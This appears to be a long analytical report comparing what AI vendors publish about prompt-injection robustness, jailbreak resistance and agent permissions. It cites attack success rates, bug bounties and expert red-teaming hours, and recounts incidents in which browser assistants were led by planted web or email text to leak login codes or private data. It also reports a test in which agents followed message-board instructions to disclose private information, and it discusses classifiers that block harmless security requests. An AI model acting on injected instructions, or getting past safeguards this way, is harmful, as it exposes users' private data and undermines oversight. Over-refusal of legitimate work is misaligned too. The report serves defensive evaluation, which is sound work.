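
The result is more puzzling when compared with that of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a reader's summary of Anthropic's results for that model, reports that it failed in one of 148 browser scenarios without safeguards. Opus 4.6 failed in 80.41% of scenarios in the same test. Mythos 5 later failed in 71 of 129 scenarios, or 55%. The two sets of scenarios differ, so either Anthropic's test became much harder or the Mythos line became much weaker. Anthropic could have shown which by running Mythos Preview on the new scenarios, but the July browser table doesn't include that model.

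### Who gets the safeguards

A consumer may use Claude through Anthropic's own products or through another company's app, which connects to the model through Anthropic's API, a paid service for developers. The July results matter differently in these two cases. Anthropic says it runs probes in "many" of its products and offers auto mode in "some". It does not say in its section on prompt injection whether API customers get either.

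Unless it is clear which safeguards come with the API, a developer should plan around the figures without safeguards. For a browser agent built on Mythos 5, that means 29.7% rather than zero. The developer can add defences, but Anthropic's results don't measure how well those work, and users of the finished app can't tell which set of figures applies. Anthropic could fix this by adding one sentence to the card that lists the API's safeguards.

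Even for its own products, Anthropic doesn't always publish results for the configurations people use. By September, auto mode was the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the company's coding tables that month compare models with the probes on and off and include no results for auto mode. Auto mode adds a second layer of protection, so people using the default settings are presumably better protected than the tables suggest, though nobody outside the company can say how much better.

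### A stronger attacker in September

In Anthropic's September test, no browser attack got past Opus 5 with auto mode in 110 scenarios, matching the earlier zero that had impressed The Decoder. In coding, however, the stronger version of Shade often succeeded even with the probes on. It got through in 18.21% of attempts against Opus 5, and at least once in all 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 34.09% of attempts against Fable 5 and 12.80% against Fable 5.1, the lowest rate of any model in the table. Anthropic deserves credit for using this attacker in its main coding benchmark from now on, because the old attacker made its models look much more robust.

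Fable 5.1's rate is again hard to interpret because, with the probes off, the cybersecurity classifier redirected about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. This is encouraging, but the classifier had probably removed the attacks that looked most like hacking, so those 2,826 requests were not a fair sample.

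The browser results show the same side effect. Without probes or auto mode, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Opus 4.8 took over in only 11% of attempts but was answering in 20 of the 29 that succeeded. Attacks worked about 17% of the time after a switch to Opus 4.8, and less than 1% of the time when Fable 5.1 kept the task. (Again, the attempts that triggered a switch may have been the more aggressive ones.) A safeguard Anthropic built to stop users from misusing the model seems to have made those users easier to attack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. It also says it checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found them all in low-severity scenarios, but it doesn't describe those scenarios.

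The September card also corrects an error. Gray Swan found that its tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had left thinking on. In July, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 without thinking succeeded in 0.39% of computer-use attempts, in a single scenario. The corrected rate is 3.57%, across four scenarios, and the probes reduce it only to 3.29%. With thinking on, the September rate is 0.18%. Turning thinking off, which a developer might do to save time or money, therefore appears to make computer-use attacks succeed about twenty times as often. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but it did so in another model's card, so anyone who reads only the July tables will get the wrong figure.

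Anthropic's earlier cards included results from a live bug bounty, in which participants attacked the newest model directly. In July, Anthropic said in a footnote that the bounty for Opus 5 was "still being set up" and promised to add the results. The prompt injection section of the September card doesn't mention a live bounty. This is a loss, because a live bounty shows what happens when people study the new model and adjust their attacks.

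### What reaches the summary

Few readers reach these tables, so the wording of the summary matters. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, criticised Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card for putting regressions below a reassuring summary.

The summary supports the complaint. In it, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 performs "broadly comparably to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview" under attack, and that its coding and computer-use scores fall between theirs. In computer use, attackers succeeded in 0.43% of single attempts against Mythos Preview, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, and in 7.14% of attempts against Opus 4.8, according to the July card. A wide range of results would fall between those two, and any of them would mean that the Mythos line had become less robust. The summary's paragraph on agents omits browsers, where Mythos 5 was weakest in July, and ends with the model's record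 result on the Gray Swan benchmark.

Nothing in that paragraph is false, and Anthropic itself published the numbers that critics used against it. Mythos 5 also scored perfectly on the browser test with auto mode on, so people with that protection may have been no worse off. But developers using the model without auto mode needed the warning.

The September summary has a similar problem. In it, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark, but doesn't mention that the new Shade succeeded in 56.87% of coding attempts without probes. Anthropic ran the tests on Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model but stricter safeguards, and 23% of the benchmark requests went to an older model. The switch made little difference to the result, since attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time after it and 0.07% otherwise, but the summary should still have named the system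 that Anthropic tested.

### OpenAI's near-perfect score

In its best-known statement about prompt injection, a December 2025 post on the Atlas browser, OpenAI said that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it to scams and social engineering. This goes further than Anthropic's statement a month earlier that the problem was "far from" solved. If OpenAI is right, users need to know how much risk remains after each round of improvements.

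For GPT-5.5, earlier in 2026, OpenAI published a single connectors score, with no breakdown by surface or number of attempts. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model withstood 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

In Gray Swan's tests, the attack success rate fell by only about two-thirds, from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. The 0.21% rate counts one attempt and the 8.5% rate counts fifteen, which explains some of the difference between them but not all of it. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within fifteen attempts about 3.1% of the time, and less often if some scenarios were easier to attack than others. Gray Swan's attacks must therefore be harder for Astra to resist than GPT-Red's.

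A likely reason is that OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra to resist malicious instructions and to evaluate the result. A model trained against one attacker will usually resist that attacker better than an unfamiliar one. OpenAI guarded against this problem in its fixed jailbreak tests, where half of the prompts came from an attacker that it had kept out of training, but it describes no such precaution for prompt injection. For users, the Gray Swan rate is therefore the better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks.

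OpenAI says little about surfaces or safeguards compared with Anthropic. The text of its card reports only a combined Gray Swan rate for all surfaces and gives no matching result for Astra with safeguards off. The card's prompt injection section also has no separate rate for a browser agent, although Atlas is the product where OpenAI expects users to encounter prompt injection.

The card's alignment section does include a relevant result. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task during which they could find a simulated message board. The board contained messages urging them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

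In this test, the agents read improper instructions in third-party content and acted on them against the user's interests, which is what happens in a prompt injection. OpenAI presents it, however, as a study of how agents communicate with each other. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% doesn't estimate everyday risk, but it shows that a model with a 96.23% defence rate on the headline test could fail more than half the time in a setting that test didn't cover. Someone looking for Sol's weaknesses in the prompt injection section would miss this result.

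### Google's paper and what came after

In May 2025, Google published one of the most informative vendor documents on prompt injection, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini on handling a user's email while an automated attacker, which adapted to Gemini's responses, tried to make it send out private details such as a passport number. They reported results with and without several defences, and found that adaptive attackers could defeat defences that had looked good against fixed attacks. They also warned that more capable models aren't necessarily more secure, over a year before Anthropic reported the browser results for Mythos 5.

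Google used such attacks to train Gemini 2.5, which it called its most secure model family to date, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. A vendor that compares its models only with their predecessors can report steady progress while falling further behind its competitors.

Google gave less detail when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025. In its announcement, it claimed "increased resistance to prompt injections" but gave no attack success rate to show how large the increase was, and didn't say who had attacked the model.

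More recently, Anthropic reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash had an attack success rate of 9.2% within fifteen attempts on the September edition of the Gray Swan benchmark, the lowest rate it reported for another company's model. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was at 1.0%. Two days later, OpenAI published a rate of 8.5% for Astra on a nearly identical edition, which would put Astra just ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

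Anthropic has an interest in publishing a chart that its models lead, though Gray Swan ran the tests. Fable 5.1's average was excellent, but its results varied by surface. The attack success rate within fifteen attempts was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use.

### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta's main publication, *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa et al., 2025), describes a free set of safeguards for developers. It includes PromptGuard, a filter for injected text, and a second model that checks whether an agent's reasoning has strayed from the user's goal. On AgentDojo, an academic benchmark of simulated office tasks, the two together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. Meta also reports that the agent completed fewer of its legitimate tasks with both in place.

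But AgentDojo's standard attacks don't adapt to the defense being tested. When Nasr and colleagues used attacks that did, PromptGuard was one of the filters that let more than 90% through. Consumers also can't learn from the LlamaFirewall results whether Meta's own assistant uses these safeguards. Anthropic's July card lists an attack success rate for Muse Spark, the assistant's underlying model, of 16.5% within fifteen attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. That was the best result for a non-Claude model that month, and Meta could reasonably have advertised it.

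In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that a model can tell it apart from instructions. They reported that it cut attack success rates from over 50% to under 2%. Spotlighting was later one of the two prompt-based defences that failed more than 95% of the time against the adaptive attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study.

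In a July 2025 post, Microsoft described combining Spotlighting with detection tools, limits on data access and blocks on known ways of getting data out. This is sensible because any single layer may fail. The post explains what the layers do, but it gives no success rate for attacks on Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, with all of them running. A month earlier, the security firm Aim Labs had revealed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

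xAI has published a number for its assistant's model, but a very limited one. Its August 2025 card for Grok 4 reports an attack success rate of 0.02, or 2%, on AgentDojo. That is one rate from a public benchmark, on simulated tasks, for a product that people use to read live posts from strangers.

In their written accounts of the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic and OpenAI name models from Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Alibaba, but none from Apple, Amazon, Microsoft or xAI. Consumers therefore can't use these accounts to compare Siri with Claude.

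The documents differ most in who attacked and in whether readers can see the effect of the safeguards:

| Vendor and document | Surfaces | Attacker | Safeguards off and on | Outsiders involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 card | Coding, computer use, browser, tool use | Automated attacker, human professionals, collected attacks | Both, except on the Gray Swan benchmark | Gray Swan |
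| OpenAI, September 2026 card | Coding, computer use and tool use, combined | Its own automated attacker, collected attacks | On only, for Astra in the outside test | Gray Swan |
| Google, May 2025 paper | Email and similar tools | Its own adaptive attackers | Both | None in the main tests |
| Meta, 2025 toolkit paper | Simulated office tasks | Fixed benchmark | Both | Academic benchmark |
| Microsoft, 2024 research paper | Text tasks such as summarising | Fixed attacks | Both | None in the main tests |
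| xAI, August 2025 card | Simulated office tasks | Fixed benchmark | One figure | Academic benchmark |

### Outside tests of AI browsers

Vendors choose the scenarios for their own tests and often use a special configuration. Outside researchers can instead attack the browser that people download. They usually report one successful attack without saying how many attempts failed, so no one can calculate a success rate from their findings, but they can show that a real product failed with all its safeguards on.

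The search company Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test its AI browser, Comet, before launch. Using four prompt injection techniques, the testers got Comet's assistant to extract private information from a user's Gmail account. Commissioning the tests was a good decision, but Comet launched in July 2025 and Trail of Bits described its findings in February 2026, so the first users had to decide whether to use the browser without seeing them.

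In August 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported that an attacker could take over a user's Perplexity account by planting a comment on a web page. The user only had to ask Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise the page, and its assistant would fetch a login code from the user's email and pass it to the attacker. Brave had told Perplexity about the flaw in July. Perplexity issued a fix within days, but Brave retested it and found it incomplete. Brave went public after a later fix seemed to work, then added that Comet was still not fully protected. Perplexity said that it had repaired the flaw with Brave's help.

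Brave sells a rival product and benefits when Comet looks unsafe. Its account is still useful because it includes the dates and the failed fix, which a success rate in a system card would not show. A vendor can honestly report that it has patched an attack while a slight variation still works.

In late 2025, Perplexity also published BrowseSafe, a detector for malicious instructions in web pages, and a benchmark for testing such detectors. Outsiders can download and attack the detector, which is more than most vendors allow. Its accuracy measures how well it recognises hostile text, but users also need to know what Perplexity's Comet browser does when the detector misses something.

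Vendors and researchers don't always agree on whether a successful attack is a flaw. In October 2025 the browser security firm LayerX reported that one click on a malicious link could make Perplexity's Comet browser send data from the user's connected email and calendar to an attacker. According to LayerX, Perplexity had replied to its private report by saying it could find no security impact.

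## What vendors publish about jailbreak resistance

Vendors also publish evidence about jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user. They make three kinds of claim that sound alike but need different evidence:

- The model refuses. The vendor has to test the model alone, with other safeguards off, on harmful requests that someone has disguised. It also has to report how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.
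- The product refuses. The vendor has to test what customers use, with the same classifiers, instructions and account settings. It should also date the result, because it can change any of these without releasing a new model.
- Nobody has found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different forbidden requests. Readers need to know who looked, for how long, with what access, on which version, and what would have counted as finding one.

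A product may refuse harmful requests that its model would have answered, because a classifier can block them. A product that resists a fixed set of jailbreak prompts can still fail after an expert spends a day trying to break it.

### Astra's refusal scores

For its September 2026 card on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested the model alone on a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models, including GPT-Red, were instructed to write prompts that would get past GPT models. The score is the share of these prompts that Astra refused.

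| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

OpenAI points out that Sol's scores are low partly because the attackers designed the prompts to beat earlier models. On a separate set of severe biology prompts, drawn from synthetic data, real use and red-teaming (attacks meant to expose weaknesses), Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time and Astra 99.8%. Sol's low scores therefore don't mean that it helps with nine in ten dangerous biology requests. Astra has clearly improved on Sol, but a fairer comparison would also include prompts that attackers developed against Astra.

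Half the prompts in each category came from the attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, to test whether Astra's robustness carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but OpenAI combines both halves in one score. If all of Astra's cybersecurity failures came from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra's refusal rate on that half would be 83%, compared with the combined score of 91.5%.

OpenAI tested the model without its production safeguards to measure the model by itself. The scores therefore don't apply to ChatGPT, where OpenAI says classifiers make jailbreaks much harder.

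OpenAI had already published the cybersecurity scores two days earlier in *Path to Astra* (2026), which gave 91.5% for Astra and 59% for Sol. This was Astra's lowest score and its smallest improvement, so OpenAI didn't choose its most flattering result. But the post didn't explain that the prompts were designed to beat earlier models, so readers didn't learn why Sol had scored so low until the card came out.

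OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that could hold a conversation and adapt to its answers. It had kept these attackers out of training too. When an attacker had n attempts, Astra succeeded only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI says in the card's text that Astra did better than earlier models, but doesn't give a rate there.

These tests are more informative than the one in the GPT-5.2 card, where OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into forbidden requests. But even a good refusal test should be paired with a test on harmless requests, because a model can score higher by refusing more requests overall, including legitimate ones. OpenAI warns that this may explain some of Luna's higher scores.

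### The same model in different products

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

In SecureBio's tests, Astra with safeguards refused a smaller share of requests than Astra alone had refused in OpenAI's biology tests. The most likely explanation is that the two organisations disagree about what the system should refuse, so SecureBio counted as failures some answers that OpenAI meant to allow. Readers can't compare refusal rates from two organisations unless both publish what they think a system should refuse.

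The result also depends on the user's account. OpenAI applies a stricter policy to accounts it considers higher-risk and a looser one to vetted security workers. Astra normally completes 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that an attacker could use a software flaw). With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defenders, it completes 92%. An outsider who tests one account therefore learns only how the product behaves under the policy applied to that account.

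Even a few written instructions can make a large difference. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests without its production classifiers. Its responses were harmless 94.67% of the time through the API and 99.53% of the time with the instructions, or system prompt, that Anthropic adds on claude.ai. The share of undesirable responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, an elevenfold reduction. (Anthropic grades this test conservatively, and many of the responses it marked down discouraged drug use while giving too much detail.)

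These were ordinary harmful requests, not jailbreaks, but the difference matters to anyone who uses Claude through another company's app, because that company has to write its own instructions.

The results can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic reported in June that Fable 5's responses on claude.ai were harmless 98.51% of the time. In September it reported 99.54% for the same model, and it attributes such differences to routine updates to its tests. The reported failure rate fell by more than two-thirds, so a reader comparing Fable 5's June result with Fable 5.1's September result would see an improvement that had little to do with the model.

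### What Fable's classifiers should block

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so Anthropic considers Fable safe enough for general release mostly because of its classifiers. For cybersecurity, a probe first screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model reviews it, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks it.

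Anthropic ran this system on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after 27 turns on average. Even with this high block rate, Fable may have given some help before the block.

When it restored access to Fable 5 in the summer, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not block. It has four categories:

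- Prohibited use includes ransomware, stealing data, and sabotage of power or water systems. The classifiers should block all of it.
- High-risk dual use includes writing exploits and penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission. Security professionals do this every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways of knowing who is asking.
- Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
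- Benign use includes debugging, patching and analysing malware. The classifiers should allow it, and any block is probably a mistake.

The list lets readers tell a jailbreak from an answer Anthropic meant to allow. A researcher who gets Fable to analyse malware, for example, hasn't jailbroken it. Anthropic also says which problems these classifiers don't cover, such as scams that involve no malware and tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt, which Anthropic publishes anyway.

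Anthropic blocks some harmless requests on purpose, in what it calls a "safety margin". A classifier can't separate harmful and harmless requests perfectly, so Anthropic has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the system blocks it. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 security requests are harmful. One setting catches 90 of them and blocks 1% of the harmless requests, or 99. A stricter setting catches 99 but blocks 5% of the harmless requests, or 495, so it stops nine more harmful requests and 396 more harmless ones. That could be a good trade if one of the nine would have led to an attack on a hospital, and a bad one if all nine attackers could have found the answer elsewhere.

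Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News (2026) noted, this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper bound on the share of sessions the safeguards disrupt, not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all Fable users, including people who never ask about security or biology, so a network administrator could see far more blocks.

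Anthropic keeps adjusting the margin. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, yet reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This was possible because it had improved the classifiers and changed what they were meant to block. For example, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, which is more useful to attackers. Fable 5.2 again has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology.

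### Who looked for a universal jailbreak

The best-known evidence of Fable 5's jailbreak resistance is a bug bounty in which about 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak. Details in Anthropic's card make this evidence weaker. In the public part of the contest, people attacked Opus 4.8, protected by similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. The 1,000 hours is an estimate based on roughly 100,000 attempts, or one every 36 seconds, which suggests many quick tries and little patient expert work. Participants found two jailbreaks, each limited to a single task.

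A smaller private contest on Fable received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Anthropic says participants in the bounty lacked API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, but real attackers can use both methods.

Anthropic's automated attacker could go back after being blocked and had up to 400 turns. It completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5 and 57% against Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards. Anthropic told SC Media that the tasks were "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage". This makes the 5% less alarming, but it also means the test covers little of what a serious attacker would want.

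The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

The institute also tested the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. According to its interim findings, which Anthropic printed in the card, the testers had a jailbreak after a few hours that worked on single questions about topics such as exploitation. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it through a long task from start to finish. They were still working on it when Anthropic released the model.

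Another outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on the same safeguards, and Fable complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests. The institute's result shows that such requests could still succeed once someone had developed an attack for this particular system, so the partner's result alone would make Fable look safer than it was.

The same caution applies to the classifier that Anthropic added after a reported jailbreak led to US export controls and Fable's suspension. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases", but this figure covers only one known attack.

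For Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed its claim to say that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is narrower than saying that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, because Anthropic's definition of a critical jailbreak also requires it to be easy to find and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that took months to discover might not qualify.

Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. In four sessions the testers produced a working exploit, but a second, less capable model had done part of the work. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced similar results alone. It may be right, but it doesn't report testing this, and whether the four sessions count as failures of Fable depends on whether it's true.

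OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and that it tries to make them hard to find. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks of Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only compute for the model under attack. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private firms then found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden help and leave the model capable enough to be useful. OpenAI gave the firms unusual access, including telling them which safeguard had blocked them, but it doesn't say how many hours they spent.

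| Tester | Target | Stated effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5.5 | 6 hours | Universal cyber jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about 2 days | Single answers, then some multi-step tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | Two single-task jailbreaks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | None |
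| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Four private firms | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | None that met OpenAI's criteria |

### Google, Meta, xAI and apps built on other models

Google, Meta and xAI have published less data that readers could compare with these results. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives the changes in automated safety scores since Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the scores themselves, so readers can't tell how often the model fails Google's tests.

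In its August 2025 card for Grok 4, xAI reports that the model answered almost none of its harmful test requests, even with a jailbreak added. The card also describes filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. This is evidence about the model and some of its safeguards, but Fable 5 also achieved a near-perfect score on prepared prompts when tested against the 30 public jailbreaks.

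Meta's LlamaFirewall paper presents PromptGuard as a universal jailbreak detector. However, a detector's accuracy doesn't measure how often an assistant refuses harmful requests, and PromptGuard did badly against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attackers. None of these documents gives the number of hours outside experts spent looking for a universal jailbreak in the finished assistant.

Many other consumer apps run on a model from a large developer. Their makers can truthfully cite the developer's refusal tests, but they have to test the app itself before claiming that it refuses harmful requests.

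### Expert hours as a public measure

The number of hours an expert needs to break a model's safeguards would be easier for the public to understand than a refusal rate. It would also better reflect real attacks, in which attackers keep trying. A refusal rate depends heavily on who wrote the prompts. Some safes are already rated by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools. Anthropic similarly says it expects Fable 5's classifiers to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

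The UK institute says the hours it spent on Fable 5 don't measure the model's relative robustness and aren't comparable with its other tests, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. The difference between six hours for GPT-5.5 and more than two days for Fable 5 therefore doesn't prove that Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak.

How quickly testers break a model also depends on their earlier work. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt one jailbreak to the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards, but that figure excludes the time it spent developing the jailbreak on a previous version. OpenAI rehires the same firms partly because they learn its systems and refine their attacks. With more practice, a firm might break the next model faster even if that model is no weaker.

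Testing hours also give only a rough estimate of how long a universal jailbreak takes to find. If every hour of work has the same small chance of producing one, 74 hours without a success show only, at 95% confidence, that the average time to find one is more than about 25 hours, and 1,000 hours show that it is more than about 330. A single success after six hours gives an even less precise estimate, since it is consistent with an average of anything from under two hours to over 200. And hours aren't really interchangeable, since a specialist may achieve more in a week than a crowd does in 1,000 hours of quick attempts.

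The comparison with safes also fails once someone finds a jailbreak, because it can spread to thousands of people who put in no effort, whereas every burglar still has to open the safe. How quickly the vendor notices and fixes the jailbreak then matters more than how long it took to find. Fixes also make the published hours out of date. When the institute tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025, OpenAI strengthened them after each round of attacks and the institute tried again, so the time needed to break one version didn't apply to the next.

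Automated attacks make hours of human effort an even less meaningful measure, because a search that would take a person weeks may soon cost a few dollars. Vendors could instead report the cost of an attack in labour and computing, though they would have to update the figure as computing became cheaper.

Most of these problems would be smaller if one team tested each vendor's current product with the same time, budget, access and forbidden tasks, and reported partial successes as well as universal jailbreaks. Vendors would still need to publish refusal rates for harmless requests, because a product could withstand weeks of expert attack by refusing to discuss security at all.

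## What vendors publish about agent permissions

Refusal training and classifiers make an attack less likely to succeed. Permissions limit the damage when an attack succeeds anyway, because someone who hijacks an agent can use only the abilities the agent already has. Vendors describe these limits in help pages and launch posts, but the descriptions don't measure how well the limits work. If a vendor writes that an agent asks before it buys anything, users still need test results to know how often it fails to ask.

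### One agent with three abilities

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel near a conference and tell a colleague which one it picked. The agent reads hotel websites, which strangers write. It can also send messages and read the user's mailbox, which contains a passport scan. One hotel page contains hidden instructions to send the scan to an address that looks like a booking desk's.

Meta's design rule is that developers should not combine these three abilities without supervision. The theft needs all three, so removing any one prevents it, even if the model is still as easy to fool.

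| Ability removed | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted pages | The planted text never reaches the agent | Similar text may arrive in an email or a calendar invitation |
| Seeing private data | The agent has no passport scan to steal | The agent may send the colleague a malicious link |
| Sending messages | The scan stays in the mailbox | The agent may recommend the attacker's hotel |

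Each ability is harder to remove than it looks. An agent allowed to visit only trusted sites can't compare unfamiliar hotels, and even a trusted site may contain reviews by strangers. The mailbox is also an untrusted source, as in the earlier inbox example.

OpenAI recommends logged-out browsing to Atlas users because it limits the agent's access to their private data. Logged-out browsing would also have helped against an attack that Brave found on Perplexity's Comet browser. While summarising a web page, a task that doesn't require access to email, the assistant fetched a login code from the user's email.

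Sending is the least obvious of the three, because an agent can leak data without sending a message, for example by filling in a form, sharing a document or requesting a web address that contains the data. Blocking all of these means restricting where the agent can connect. OpenAI does this when it runs Codex, its coding agent, inside the company. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. That works for programmers, who mostly use the same few services, but not for someone looking for a hotel, who has no fixed list of sites to visit.

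### What the defaults allow

Vendors usually require approval for some uses of an ability rather than removing it altogether. A user's protection therefore depends on which uses require approval and on the default settings.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a help page, lists four settings for connected apps, which could include an email account:

- "Always ask" means that ChatGPT asks before reading or changing anything.
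- "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but not make changes without asking.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets it take low-risk actions without asking, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be denied.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts.

ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" setting applies unless another policy overrides it. By default, then, ChatGPT can apparently read a connected mailbox without asking each time, and the main safeguard against a hijacked assistant emailing the contents to an attacker is a confirmation before sending. OpenAI lists sending an email, along with purchases, deletions and changes to sharing settings, among the actions that "may require additional review", which leaves users unsure whether they will see a prompt. OpenAI does leave "Allow all actions" out of the standard account-wide menu, so people who want to turn off all prompts generally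 have to do it one app or account at a time.

OpenAI has chosen a stricter default for workspace agents, which companies build inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that can change something require human approval unless the agent's author decides otherwise. An employee who uses a colleague's agent therefore relies on that colleague's choice.

Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, have all three abilities and keep working after the user closes the chat. Each one works on a separate cloud computer, where it can browse the web, and users can link it to over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). A supervised mode like Atlas's Watch Mode, which is supposed to pause the agent when the user looks away, would defeat the purpose of dots. OpenAI relies on other controls. When dots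 start research themselves, they use read-only tools, and they leave sensitive tasks, such as changing a password, to the user. Users can write Custom Rules that block an action or require approval for it, and can follow and redirect the work in Activity View. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts.

Defaults can change quickly. At launch, dots were off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled them. About nine weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they were on by default for those customers and available to Plus subscribers worldwide. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that dots could now also sign in to websites through a password manager, and that Plus users in the US were getting Wallet, a feature that completes purchases with the user's approval.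 An administrator who read the September documents and kept dots off by doing nothing would have needed to turn them off by December.

Sometimes the product itself is discontinued. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI promised that the agent would ask permission before taking consequential actions. OpenAI now labels that post outdated, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, sends users to a newer product, ChatGPT Work. Users can't rely on the old promise to know when the new product will ask permission.

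Anthropic has changed its defaults too. Claude Code used to ask before running commands or modifying files. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, so a classifier now handles most approvals. According to the software blog hyrax.dev, Enterprise and API customers still have to opt in. OpenAI, by contrast, switched dots on for its largest customers.

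| Product | What happens by default | Who decides on riskier actions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT connected apps | Low-risk actions go ahead | The user, or ChatGPT denies the action |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | Actions that change something need approval | A person, unless the agent's author changes this |
| Dots | Self-started research is read-only | A separate automatic check, and the user for some actions |
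| Claude Code, individual and Team plans | Auto mode is on | A classifier |
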